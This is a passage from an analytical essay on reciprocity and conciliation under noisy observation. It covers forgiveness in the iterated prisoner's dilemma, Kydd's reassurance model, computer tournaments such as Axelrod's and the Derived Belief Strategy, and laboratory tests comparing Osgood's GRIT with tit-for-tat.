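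That is a large improvement, but the pair still cooperates fully in only 31 percent of rounds. They spend 62 percent alternating, and A's initiatives don't change that because A makes them only during lock-ins. If A instead forgives a third of observed defections, with the same tit-for-tat partner, A earns 1.55 points a round. Forgiveness gets the pair out of alternations as well as lock-ins. So a player who faces frequent negative errors needs to forgive some defections routinely, rather than wait for a lock-in.

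These figures don't show a drawback of positive noise, because B uses tit-for-tat in all of them. In simulations, Signorino (1996, *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*) found that positive noise helps forgiving strategies escape perpetual defection but also opens them to exploitation.

Lucky mistakes play the same part in the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, by the economists Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026). An older player from one group meets a younger player from another. Each player remembers only whether the opponent they met when young seemed to choose peace or conflict, and that memory is wrong with probability ε. Some groups always fight, and the rest would prefer peace if they felt safe. Once two peaceable groups are in conflict, it ends only when a young player mistakes conflict for peace. Conflict therefore lasts longer when players see more accurately,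 with an average length of 1/ε periods, or 20 periods at an error rate of 5 percent and 100 at 1 percent.

### What a first concession reveals

The calculations for the donation game assume that B follows a rule. A is unsure whether B reciprocates, but does not need to know what B wants. In many conflicts, however, each side worries mainly about whether the other wants security or expansion. A concession may then be worth making because the rival can learn from it about the side that makes it.

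The best-known model of this is by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Its main result, from *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd illustrates this with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model with the following payoffs.

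| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | −1 | −1 |

A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the partner, and a hostile player prefers to exploit. By this definition both players in the donation game are hostile, since each gets 3 points for exploiting the other and 2 for mutual cooperation. They cooperate only for the sake of later rounds. Kydd's model has just two rounds, so whether a player is benign or hostile matters much more.

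Each player knows their own type and believes that the partner is benign with probability t, which Kydd calls trust. Both choose a move, see what the other did, and choose again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a weight α. If α is 0.5, half as much is at stake in the first round.

The analysis works backwards from the second round, in which a hostile player always defects. A benign player who then believes the partner is benign with probability t′ expects 2t′ − (1 − t′) from cooperating and t′ from defecting, so cooperating is better if t′ is above one half. Two benign players who start with less trust will both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, unless something in the first round raises their trust above one half.

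A first-round concession can do so if benign players make it and hostile players don't. Suppose everyone expects that pattern. For each type, conceding has to be compared with defecting (own working from the payoffs above):

- A benign player who concedes expects α(3t − 1) in the first round. In the second, the player cooperates with a benign partner and defects against a hostile one, which adds 2t. A benign player who defects expects αt and then nothing, because the partner now takes them for hostile. Conceding is better if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t).
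- A hostile player who defects expects 2αt and then nothing. A hostile player who fakes a concession expects α(2t − 1) at first, and then 2t from exploiting a partner who has been taken in. Defecting is better if α is above 2t.

The concession therefore separates the types if α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), for any t below one half. These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for their laboratory test of the model. The pattern appeared in that test but was much weaker than predicted.

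When t = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a benign player expects 0.2 points from conceding and 0.1 from defecting, while a hostile player expects 0.1 from conceding and 0.2 from defecting. By conceding, the hostile player gives up the chance to exploit a benign partner straight away, and at these stakes the prospect of a bigger betrayal later doesn't make up for it.

| Trust t | First-round stakes that separate the types | Second-round stakes as a multiple of the first |
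|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 9 to 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 to 4 | 0.25 to 1.25 |

Outside this range, the first round doesn't reliably show who is hostile. If the stakes are higher, benign players don't dare to concede, and everyone defects in both rounds. If the stakes are lower, hostile players sometimes concede, so a concession is only partly convincing. If trust is above one half and the stakes are low, everyone cooperates in the first round, so nobody learns anything, and hostile players defect in the second. Yoder and Haynes note in a footnote that mutual defection in both rounds is always an equilibrium, whatever the stakes. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better. But its existence means that the right concession makes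 reassurance possible without guaranteeing it, since both sides also have to understand what the concession is supposed to show.

The last column of the table bears on Osgood's advice to take "somewhat larger" steps after a return. At t = 0.2, the next step can be up to two and a half times as large as the first. Beyond that, a hostile partner does better to return the first step and wait. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies this over many rounds. In its model, one player repeatedly decides how much to entrust to another, who can cooperate or betray, and only the second knows how much they would gain from betrayal. Raising the stakes too quickly gives bad partners a reason to hold off until more is at stake. In the equilibrium the paper finds, the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation is viable whatever the mix of types. This partly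 answers Wheeler's worry that a partner who is reliable in small things may cheat in large ones. Bad partners still cheat eventually, but slow growth leads many of them to do it while the loss is small. However, the model assumes that a betrayal is unmistakable and ends the relationship at once.

### When the other side misreads the signal

Now suppose that players misread first-round moves with probability e, and that benign players concede while hostile ones defect. Someone who sees a concession should put the chance that the partner is benign at

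t(1 − e)/[t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e].

An observed concession raises trust, the probability that the partner is benign, above one half whenever the misreading rate e is below the initial level of trust t (own working). With t = 0.2, trust rises to 83 percent when e is 5 percent, 69 percent when e is 10 percent, and exactly 50 percent when e is 20 percent.

A benign player who sees a concession still can't be sure that the partner saw theirs, and the calculation above ignores this doubt. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) calls doubt about the other side's beliefs "misunderstanding". It treats this as a separate source of conflict from mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misperception, which is imperfect observation of its actions. A benign partner who misread the player's concession will defect in the second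 round, so the player should multiply the chance above by 1 − e before comparing it with one half. With t = 0.2, this lowers the highest tolerable error rate from 20 percent to about 15.

Errors also make benign players less willing to concede, because the partner may miss the concession. The lower limit on α becomes 2t(1 − 2e) and the upper limit becomes [2t(1 − e)² − e]/(1 − 2t) (own working). At t = 0.2, the range for α shrinks from 0.40–0.67 without errors to 0.36–0.52 at an error rate of 5 percent and 0.32–0.37 at 10 percent. It disappears at an error rate of about 13 percent. So when players can misread each other, there is a level of trust below which no single concession can separate the types. That level is about 5 percent if they misread one move in a hundred, and 12 percent if they misread one in twenty.

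GRIT uses a series of concessions, which helps because each further one observed multiplies the odds that the partner is benign by (1 − e)/e. If trust is only 5 percent and the error rate e is 10 percent, one observed concession raises trust to 32 percent, which is too little, but a second raises it to 81 percent (own calculation). Hostile players must still have too much to lose from faking any of the steps, and the errors must be independent. An observer who attributes the first concession to trickery will probably do the same with the second, so repetition then adds very little.

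Osgood wanted governments to announce their steps in public, which should make the steps harder to misread. Publicity carries a risk in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, where older players can send a costly message of reassurance before the two sides act. If these messages stay private, they make new conflicts less likely but don't affect how long a conflict lasts. If they sometimes leak, everybody later knows whether the reassurance worked. A public success can then lead to permanent peace, but a public failure can lead to permanent conflict because later players stop believing such messages. If one side in a long feud expects the first few steps to fail, it may be safer to begin privately.

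### Too cheap to believe or too dangerous to make

Many scholars of international relations doubt that states can find a concession of the right size. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". A safe concession proves nothing, because a hostile state could make it too, and a frightened state won't risk one large enough to be convincing. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage, which seems to favour reassurance, doesn't make it easier. Every state then prefers defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little, and a state has to make very large concessions to show benign motives. Montgomery finds that states can reveal their motives without endangering their security only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

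Kydd replies that a suitable concession always exists. Benign and hostile states lose equally if someone exploits their cooperation, but only hostile states would gain by exploiting the other side. A benign state is therefore always willing to risk a little more than a hostile one, so there must be stakes at which only the benign state concedes. Less trust calls for a smaller first step. In a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote from the 2005 book, Kydd concludes that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

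The algebra supports this, but the range of first steps that work can be very narrow. At t = 0.1, the first step has to put between 20 and 25 percent of the later stakes at risk. A government would have to know how much its rival trusts it, and both would have to agree on what the step is worth. Few real concessions can be sized that precisely. If one side withdraws troops and values the move at a fifth of the eventual settlement, the other may value it at only a tenth and suspect a trick.

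The argument also depends on the two types having the same amount to lose. The range disappears once a benign player at t = 0.2 loses one and a half times as much as a hostile one when a partner exploits the first step (own working). A benign player might lose more because it is weaker or has other enemies. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that cutting forces, limiting arms and depending on a rival for trade all make an honest state more vulnerable, sometimes to third parties outside the dispute. Honest states then make only weak concessions, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

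Yoder's other main point is that a hostile state that expects to be stronger later has good reason to behave well now, since bad behaviour would provoke its rivals while they can still hold it back. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers in the early 2000s found China's cooperation so hard to interpret. In Kydd's model, growing power raises what a hostile player can win in the second round. At t = 0.2, if that prize grows by more than two-thirds while the rest of the model stays the same, no first step separates the types (own working). Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than signalling resolve but still possible.

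Sebastian Rosato is much more pessimistic. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic character reliably reveals its intentions. Kydd and other scholars responded in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Rosato remains pessimistic in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), which holds that great powers are always in this predicament and that it nearly always makes them compete. Yoder and Haynes think such pessimism cannot follow from rational calculation alone, because a rational state would learn from a concession that hostile states are less likely to make. Rosato's view may well describe how frightened people behave, but a signal can be useful without being fully reliable. With the payoffs in Kydd's model, it only has to raise trust above one half.

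The right size for a concession is easier to hit when the relationship will last longer. In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe study people who can make a visible, costly investment before a relationship begins, such as learning a community's language. Impatient people, who would cheat at the first opportunity, make the same investment as patient people unless it costs more than they could gain from cheating once. With the paper's simulation values, only patient people invest when the cost is between 0.25 and 1.5 times the benefit of being trusted once (own calculation from the paper's conditions). The range is wide because patient people collect the reward over many rounds, while cheats collect it only once. The investment is also safer than a concession in a feud, since the partner cannot exploit it.

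Tit-for-tat encourages a partner to cooperate but makes it harder to learn what the partner wants, because it rewards concessions from everybody, including hostile partners who are patient enough to wait for the return. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) makes this point with a model and the example of British foreign policy before the First World War. A highly reciprocal state gives hostile rivals a strong incentive to behave well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of their aims. A less reciprocal state learns more from a rival's concessions but gives up some cooperation from hostile rivals in the meantime. Strict reciprocity may be all a player needs if the relationship will stay roughly as it is, but the sincerity of early concessions matters much more if the partner will one day be strong enough to ignore retaliation.

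## Computer tournaments and simulations with errors

The calculations so far pair each player with a single partner whose rule is known. In a computer tournament, a program plays every other entrant without knowing its rule, and the program's average score decides its rank. In an evolutionary simulation, successful rules also spread at the expense of unsuccessful ones, so the mix of partners changes over time. In both, the results depend heavily on which other rules take part.

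### Tit-for-tat without errors

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Neither tournament included errors in the moves. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a move. In the second tournament, entrants did not know how long a game would last, and each pair played five games of between 63 and 308 moves.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the repeats and averaged 2.88 points a move. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 percent and averaged 2.86. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for ending mutual defection and alternating retaliation. It also checks the partner's record every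 25 moves and starts defecting if the partner seems to play at random or mostly defects. Its design roughly matches the combination that Patchen recommended several years later, with reciprocity as the general policy and a separate way out of lock-ins.

Those routines were seldom needed in a field where programs cooperated 75 percent of the time. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate well with it. When Knight and colleagues added the programs from a later tournament, two generous variants of tit-for-tat and Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit-for-tat, even without errors. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for success and the exact payoffs.

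### Errors and the mix of partners

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held a tournament with noise in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The programs that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. The sociologist Peter Kollock reached a similar conclusion in *An Eye for an Eye Leaves Everyone Blind* (1993), using simulations in which players could misperceive each other's contributions.

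The benefit of generosity depends on the partners. The next table shows long-run points per round in the donation game for tit-for-tat and for generous tit-for-tat with g = ⅓, when players misread 5 percent of moves (own calculations).

| Partner | Tit-for-tat earns | Generous tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| Always defects | −0.05 | −0.37 |
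| Always cooperates | 2.05 | 2.03 |

The generous player gains most with strict partners, because they cannot end a feud themselves. In a field of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, generosity is an advantage until defectors make up about two-thirds of the field. If the other players are already generous, the advantage ends when defectors reach only 19 percent. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bendor, 1993) describes a general trade-off of this kind between cooperating and being hard to exploit.

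*Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a reply to Kollock, examines games where errors are rare. The case for generosity is much weaker there. If players misread one move in a thousand and meet fifty times, forgiving a third of defections adds only about 0.04 points a round with a tit-for-tat partner but loses about 0.33 with a partner who always defects. Generosity therefore stops improving a player's average score once about one partner in ten always defects (own calculation).

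*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, an ecological simulation and theoretical analysis to study random errors in carrying out a choice. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. This fits the table, since a generous player has much less to gain from partners who can already end a cycle of retaliation. The paper also found that Pavlov was not robust.

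Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 percent chance of flipping each move. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth place but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, less than both the average and tit-for-tat's 70 percent.

That seems to contradict Bendor and colleagues, whose successful programs cooperated more than their partners. But Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues point out that many would probably have added some way of forgiving accidents if they had expected any. The rerun shows which of the existing programs coped best with errors, but it is little evidence of how a well-designed generous program would have done.

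The more elaborate of the old programs also did well in much larger tournaments. Among 272 strategies, the highest-placed of Axelrod's original entries came fifth when 1 percent of moves went wrong and third when 5 percent did. Routines that were unnecessary against cooperative opponents without errors became useful once an error could set off mutual retaliation.

### Errors in one direction

Tournament organisers usually flip moves in both directions at the same rate. *Not a Monolith* (2026), for example, describes a tournament between strategies from Chinese language models, with 1,000 rounds per match and a 10 percent chance of flipping each action. But if players cooperate three-quarters of the time, three-quarters of the flips turn cooperation into defection, so the noise is mostly negative even though the rates are equal.

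Signorino varied the direction of the noise. Negative noise set off alternating retaliation or permanent defection among strategies quick to retaliate, although generosity and contrition reduced the damage. Positive noise freed forgiving strategies from feuds but exposed them to exploitation. Neutral noise combined the effects of both.

The donation game shows why positive noise is dangerous for a forgiving player. A constant defector earns 1.8 points a round from a player who forgives 60 percent of defections, while an honest partner earns 2. If the player mistakes one defection in six for cooperation, the defector also earns 2, and honesty no longer has an advantage. Negative noise at the same rate also removes the incentive to be honest. The player sometimes punishes cooperation, which lowers the honest partner's earnings to 1.8, the same as the defector's (own calculations).

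When a player is trying to keep a partner cooperating, the danger under positive noise is that defection goes unnoticed, and better monitoring helps. Under negative noise, cooperation goes unrewarded, and a partner who was never hostile may stop cooperating.

Contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers in Signorino's simulations, whether the players were alike or mixed. The evolutionary runs generally moved from a mixture of strategies towards cooperative norms, which often included contrite tit-for-tat and were sometimes dominated by it. These findings and Wu and Axelrod's result make a good case for contrition, but only where players know about their own mistakes.

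### Telling an accident from a change of policy

A 2005 tournament used errors that contrition could not handle. In its noisy category, 165 programs played with a 10 percent chance that any intended move would be switched to its opposite. The other player saw the switched move, but the program that made it was not told of the switch. Au and Nau (2006) describe in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* how their entry, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), dealt with this.

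DBS models the partner's recent behaviour and looks for rules the partner has followed without exception, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. When a move breaks one of these rules, DBS carries on as if the rule still held, rather than retaliating at once, and checks the next few moves. It treats the odd behaviour as an accident if it stops, and as a change of policy if it continues, in which case DBS adjusts.

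Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS, and all finished in the top 25. The best came third with an average score of 408.0, behind programs that scored 433.8 and 414.1. Each of those two had teammates in the tournament that were designed to give it points. According to Au and Nau, DBS would have won if the organisers had limited each team to ten programs.

DBS came first in later tournaments without such teams. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports a tournament, repeated 50,000 times, in which 5 percent of moves were flipped. DBS had the best median score, followed by two computer-trained programs that had trained with noise and three that had trained without it. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 1,150 tournaments among strategies drawn at random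 from a pool of 195, with error rates of up to 10 percent and games of up to 200 moves. DBS's median rank was first.

These results suggest that a player can do better than generous tit-for-tat by forgiving selectively. DBS tolerates an isolated defection but soon retaliates against a long run of them, so it loses a few points whenever the partner really does turn hostile. It also needs a predictable partner. Au and Nau say it works well against players who mostly follow fixed rules, so a partner who forgives at random is probably harder for it to predict.

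DBS is designed to protect existing cooperation. Au and Nau report that in their experience it is hard to restore cooperation after a slide into mutual defection, so they preferred to tolerate some defections beforehand. When a rival has a long record of hostility, its first friendly move departs from the pattern, and DBS would wait to see whether the change continued. This is a reason for GRIT's persistence, since a single concession could easily be mistaken for an error.

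Glynatsi and colleagues' data include a rough measure of how concessions fared. They compared how often each program cooperated after a round of mutual defection with its rank. Programs that conceded more often tended to finish lower, with a correlation of 0.55 in the noisy tournaments and 0.41 in those without noise. This counts against conceding to everybody, but it doesn't settle the value of a planned initiative. The measure doesn't separate programs that cooperate regardless of what the partner does from programs that concede for a while and then stop. It also averages over all partners, many of whom would never have responded. Some tournament winners did try to recover from mutual defection.

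Forgiving a partner who had just exploited the program hurt its ranking less in tournaments with noise. With other measured traits held constant, a program that always forgave would rank lower than one that never did by about 30 percent of the field without noise, but by only about 6 percent with noise. The winners typically forgave about half the time. Glynatsi and colleagues advise being more generous when there are errors, but they also found that successful programs in noisy tournaments did not cooperate more than the average entrant.

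Au and Nau took the idea for DBS from a story about the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets when a salvo landed, and both sides took cover. A German then climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted what they had already seen of the German infantry. DBS similarly compares a move with the other player's past behaviour, but that player cannot apologise. The programs in these tournaments also had no way to announce a concession in advance, which Osgood wanted governments to do.

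### Starting cooperation among hostile players

Mueller (1987), in *Optimal Retaliation for Optimal Cooperation*, found that GRIM was the best rule for establishing cooperation among non-cooperators, but a restrained version of tit-for-tat was better at maintaining it. Under GRIM, a player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

GRIM players make one friendly offer and never repeat it, but they can spread through a population without changing how any defector behaves, because they lose very little to defectors and earn more from one another. A government in an arms race cannot wait for its rival to die out and has to change the rival's behaviour, so this result is weaker evidence against GRIT than it first appears.

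GRIM is also very fragile. If two GRIM players each misread 5 percent of moves, their cooperation lasts only about ten rounds on average before one of them mistakes a cooperative move for a defection (own calculation). Even a low error rate can matter in evolution. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), every new strategy has some minimum chance of cooperating and of defecting in any situation. Populations lose efficiency in some games when that minimum reaches about 1 percent.

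A rule called Firm but Fair comes closer to making initiatives. A player using it defects only after being exploited, and so follows every round of mutual defection with a concession. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that two Firm but Fair players soon return to cooperation after an accidental defection if they take turns, but get stuck in alternating retaliation, like two tit-for-tat players, if they move at the same time. Against a constant defector, a Firm but Fair player concedes on every other move indefinitely.

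Neill set three requirements for a better rule in the turn-taking game. Players using the rule should be able to cooperate with each other, resist constant defectors and exploit partners who always cooperate. The last requirement prevents the drift towards unconditional cooperation that Boyd and Mathew call indirect invasion. Tit-for-tat, Pavlov and Firm but Fair all fail at least one of the three. A group of rules with longer memories, which Neill calls Firm Pavlov, meets them all and did very well in round-robin and evolutionary tests.

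The requirement to exploit unconditional cooperators creates a problem for GRIT. If a player keeps making concessions that aren't returned, a Firm Pavlov partner may conclude that the player is an unconditional cooperator and continue to defect. Osgood's provision for a measured response to exploitation would help, as long as the partner sees the response before drawing that conclusion.

None of these games starts in mutual defection. Neill generally has players start as if all earlier moves had been cooperative, and the code of Axelrod's second tournament also gives each program a cooperative previous move. Mutual defection then arises only from errors or from the strategies themselves. A strategy that rarely gets locked into mutual defection can therefore rank high even if it is useless for escaping it, and a GRIT player gets no credit for its main strength, the ability to end a conflict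 already under way.

### Concessions that grow

Most tournament programs can only cooperate or defect, so they cannot make the small first step that Osgood recommended. Roberts and Sherratt (1998), in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, simulated players who choose how much to invest in a partner. Under their raise-the-stakes rule, a player invests very little at first, then slightly more each time the partner matches or exceeds its last investment. This rule produced cooperation in a population that included cheats.

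Raise-the-stakes, like GRIT, starts small and grows gradually. But when the partner doesn't respond, a raise-the-stakes player stops raising, while a GRIT player continues at about the same level of risk. The simulations therefore support starting small but provide little evidence about persisting without a response.

Starting small also gives up some of the gains from cooperation. If two players in the donation game begin at a tenth of the full stakes and add a tenth each round, by the time they reach full cooperation each has earned 9 fewer points than if both had played tit-for-tat. In return, a player who meets a constant defector loses 0.1 points instead of 1. If every partner is either a defector or someone who uses the same rule as the player, starting small earns more only when more than about nine partners in ten are defectors (own calculation, without errors or discounting). On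 points alone, starting higher is usually better. The better argument for a small first step is that some players, such as states with their security at risk, cannot risk the full loss even once.

Killingback and Doebeli (1999) raised a different objection in *"Raise the Stakes" Evolves into a Defector*. If the size of the first investment and of each increase can evolve, selection favours players who invest slightly less than their partners, until hardly any cooperation remains. This seriously weakens the rule as an account of how cooperation evolves among animals. It matters less for two governments that choose policies deliberately, although each would still be tempted to offer a little less than it received.

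People do seem to play somewhat like this. In the experiment reported in *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each donation. Participants gave more over successive rounds, both to a confederate who returned exactly what they gave and to a partner who was free to choose. Their donations also closely followed increases and decreases in their partners' donations. This could be a weakness if donations were sometimes misread, because a donation that looked smaller than it was would prompt a smaller one in return.

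## Direct comparisons of GRIT and tit-for-tat in the laboratory and between states

Psychologists have tested GRIT with the announcements that the tournaments left out. In these experiments, people play against a simulated opponent whose script can include messages as well as moves, and the experimenter compares how much people cooperate with each version of the script.

### GRIT and tit-for-tat in an arms race game

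The most direct comparison is Betz's (1991) *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*. Forty men and forty women played a prisoner's dilemma presented as an arms race, with six choices in each round instead of two. The simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated with the participant or stayed silent. Each of the four conditions had about twenty people if the groups were equal.

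People cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with the tit-for-tat opponent, and most of all when the GRIT opponent also communicated. They also took advantage of the GRIT opponent more often, though they deceived it less when it communicated explicitly. Betz concluded that GRIT needs explicit communication to work best, and may need changes that protect its user from exploitation.

In some of Betz's games, the tit-for-tat opponent also communicated, which helps to explain an older result. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) found more cooperation with GRIT than with tit-for-tat, but its GRIT opponent announced its choices while its tit-for-tat opponent said nothing, so people might have cooperated simply because someone was talking to them. In Betz's experiment, tit-for-tat with communication still produced less cooperation than announced GRIT.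 This makes sense because a GRIT player promises a concession that the partner had no reason to expect, while a tit-for-tat player announces only what the partner could work out from the last round.

Betz's result is better evidence for announced concessions than for silent ones, because GRIT's average lead may come mostly from the games with communication. Without communication, GRIT players may have done little better than tit-for-tat players.

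A 1995 follow-up tested adding tit-for-tat to GRIT as a remedy for exploitation. In it, 120 people played a six-choice game against an opponent that used either GRIT or a combination of GRIT and tit-for-tat, with varying levels of communication. The combination had no advantage over ordinary GRIT, possibly because GRIT already includes a measured response to exploitation.

The follow-up was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If people's cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a comparison between two groups of sixty has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 13 points or more (own calculation).

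### More cooperation, fewer points

A rule can draw more cooperation from the partner and still earn its user fewer points. In the donation game, a player who cooperates in a share x of rounds, with a partner who cooperates in a share y, earns 3y − x points a round. A tit-for-tat player copies the partner, so over a long game x and y are equal and the player earns 2y. A GRIT player usually gives more cooperation than they get back, and earns more than a tit-for-tat player only if the extra cooperation received is more than a third of the extra cooperation given. The next table illustrates this with invented cooperation rates.

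| Player's rule | Player cooperates | Partner cooperates | Player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GRIT, weak response | 90% | 60% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| GRIT, stronger response | 90% | 70% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, GRIT draws more cooperation than tit-for-tat but earns fewer points for the player using it. An experimenter who counts only the participants' cooperative moves would call GRIT the better rule. So would a mediator who cares about both sides, since the pair earns 3 points a round instead of 2. A player who has to justify the policy by their own score might disagree.

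GRIT can do better than tit-for-tat much more easily when the two sides are locked in mutual defection. A tit-for-tat player earns 0 in that situation, so a GRIT player who cooperates in 90 percent of rounds does better if the partner cooperates in more than 30 percent. To do better than a tit-for-tat player who already gets cooperation half the time, the same GRIT player would need the partner to cooperate in more than 63 percent. Experiments between strangers therefore probably underestimate GRIT's value for its main purpose, ending such deadlocks.

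Tit-for-tat players are well protected against a lasting imbalance. Each of their moves after the first repeats the partner's previous move, so the two players' totals of cooperative moves can differ only because of the tit-for-tat player's first move and the partner's last one. In a game with two choices, the tit-for-tat player can therefore give at most one more cooperative move than they receive, however long the game lasts (own working, without errors). A partner can still exploit them often, but has to let them win a round before doing so again. A GRIT player has no such guarantee and depends on the measured response to keep the imbalance small.

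### Lindskold's experiments

Much of the laboratory evidence for GRIT comes from Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University who reviewed the research bearing on Osgood's proposal in 1978. In his experiment with Collins the same year, 32 groups and 32 individuals each played thirty rounds against one of four scripts. The GRIT script began with a general statement of intent, announced specific choices and included some retaliation against exploitation. The second script was competitive and made deceptive announcements, the third played tit-for-tat without announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time.

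Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with any of the other scripts. Lindskold and Collins point out that the result for groups could have been different, since earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals and sometimes less cooperative. The group result matters for foreign policy because governments decide in groups. But the groups believed they were playing against an individual, and only eight groups played against each script if the experimenters divided them evenly.

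GRIT's lead disappeared in the last ten rounds, when all four scripts switched to constant cooperation without announcements and people's behaviour converged. Steady cooperation may have made the people who had faced the other scripts more cooperative, or those who had trusted the GRIT opponent may have started to exploit it. The script no longer reacted to anything, so it would not have retaliated. In the donation game, ten rounds of defection against an opponent that always cooperates earn 30 points, compared with 20 for cooperating.

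Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, used a design closer to a relationship with a poor history. The 96 participants, half of them women, faced an opponent who cooperated only half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. In the middle ten rounds, the opponent either kept cooperating half the time, as a control, or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. The control is useful because people might warm to an opponent who starts to cooperate, even without GRIT.

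Participants in the 1979 experiment chose before the opponent, after it or at the same time. Someone who chooses after a GRIT player can check that the promised concession has arrived before risking anything, but can also take it without reciprocating. Someone who chooses first must rely on the announcement alone. A 1971 experiment by Oskamp found that tit-for-tat drew more cooperation when the player using it always moved second, since the other side then could not exploit that player even for one round. A GRIT player cannot always move second, because the policy is to go first.

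Lindskold and colleagues later studied the wording of announcements. Lindskold and Finch (1981) and Lindskold, Han and Betz (1986) found that people returned concessions more readily when the opponent explained them as an attempt to bring about mutual cooperation. Such an explanation makes it harder to read a concession as flattery or weakness. This supports Osgood's advice to present each step as part of a deliberate policy.

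Who makes the concession also matters. Lindskold and Bennett found in 1973 that people were most likely to return concessions from an opponent with more power to threaten them and least likely to return those from a weaker one. A strong player's generosity may look more sincere because the player could have got their way without it, or people may see no prospect of exploiting a strong opponent. If people respond to sincerity, a weaker side can make up for its position by choosing a concession that involves a visible sacrifice, as the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat did by travelling to Jerusalem in 1977. But if they respond to fear of retaliation, such a sacrifice could make matters worse.

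In a more recent experiment, *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) placed people in simulated conflicts over resources or identity and had the other side offer either economic aid or an apology. Barkat measured readiness to negotiate by empathy, distrust, anger and similar attitudes. In the resource conflict, the apology improved five of the six attitudes that stand in the way of negotiation, and aid worked no better. Both helped in the identity conflict, where people started with less trust.

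That result is encouraging for anyone who has little to concede. But attitudes in a simulation are weak evidence that the other side would make concessions in return. An apology also requires someone to accept blame, and after a misreading neither side thinks it has done anything wrong. A GRIT step is more practical in this respect because a government can take it without admitting fault.

The evidence for GRIT comes from a small circle of researchers. The main support for Lindskold's results that appears independent is Betz's 1991 comparison, but Betz co-authored Lindskold's 1986 experiment. A replication in an unconnected laboratory would therefore be more valuable than another from the same group, though the connection is no reason to doubt the findings. Results can depend on where an experiment is run. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports that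 when psychologists in eight cities in the United States and Europe ran the same bargaining experiment, the results differed as much between American sites as between countries.

### Who exploits kindness

Conciliation does much worse without any retaliation. In a 1965 experiment by Shure, Meeker and Hansford, people faced a pacifist opponent who refused to use force against them. Even some people who had not planned to exploit the pacifist at the start ended up doing so.

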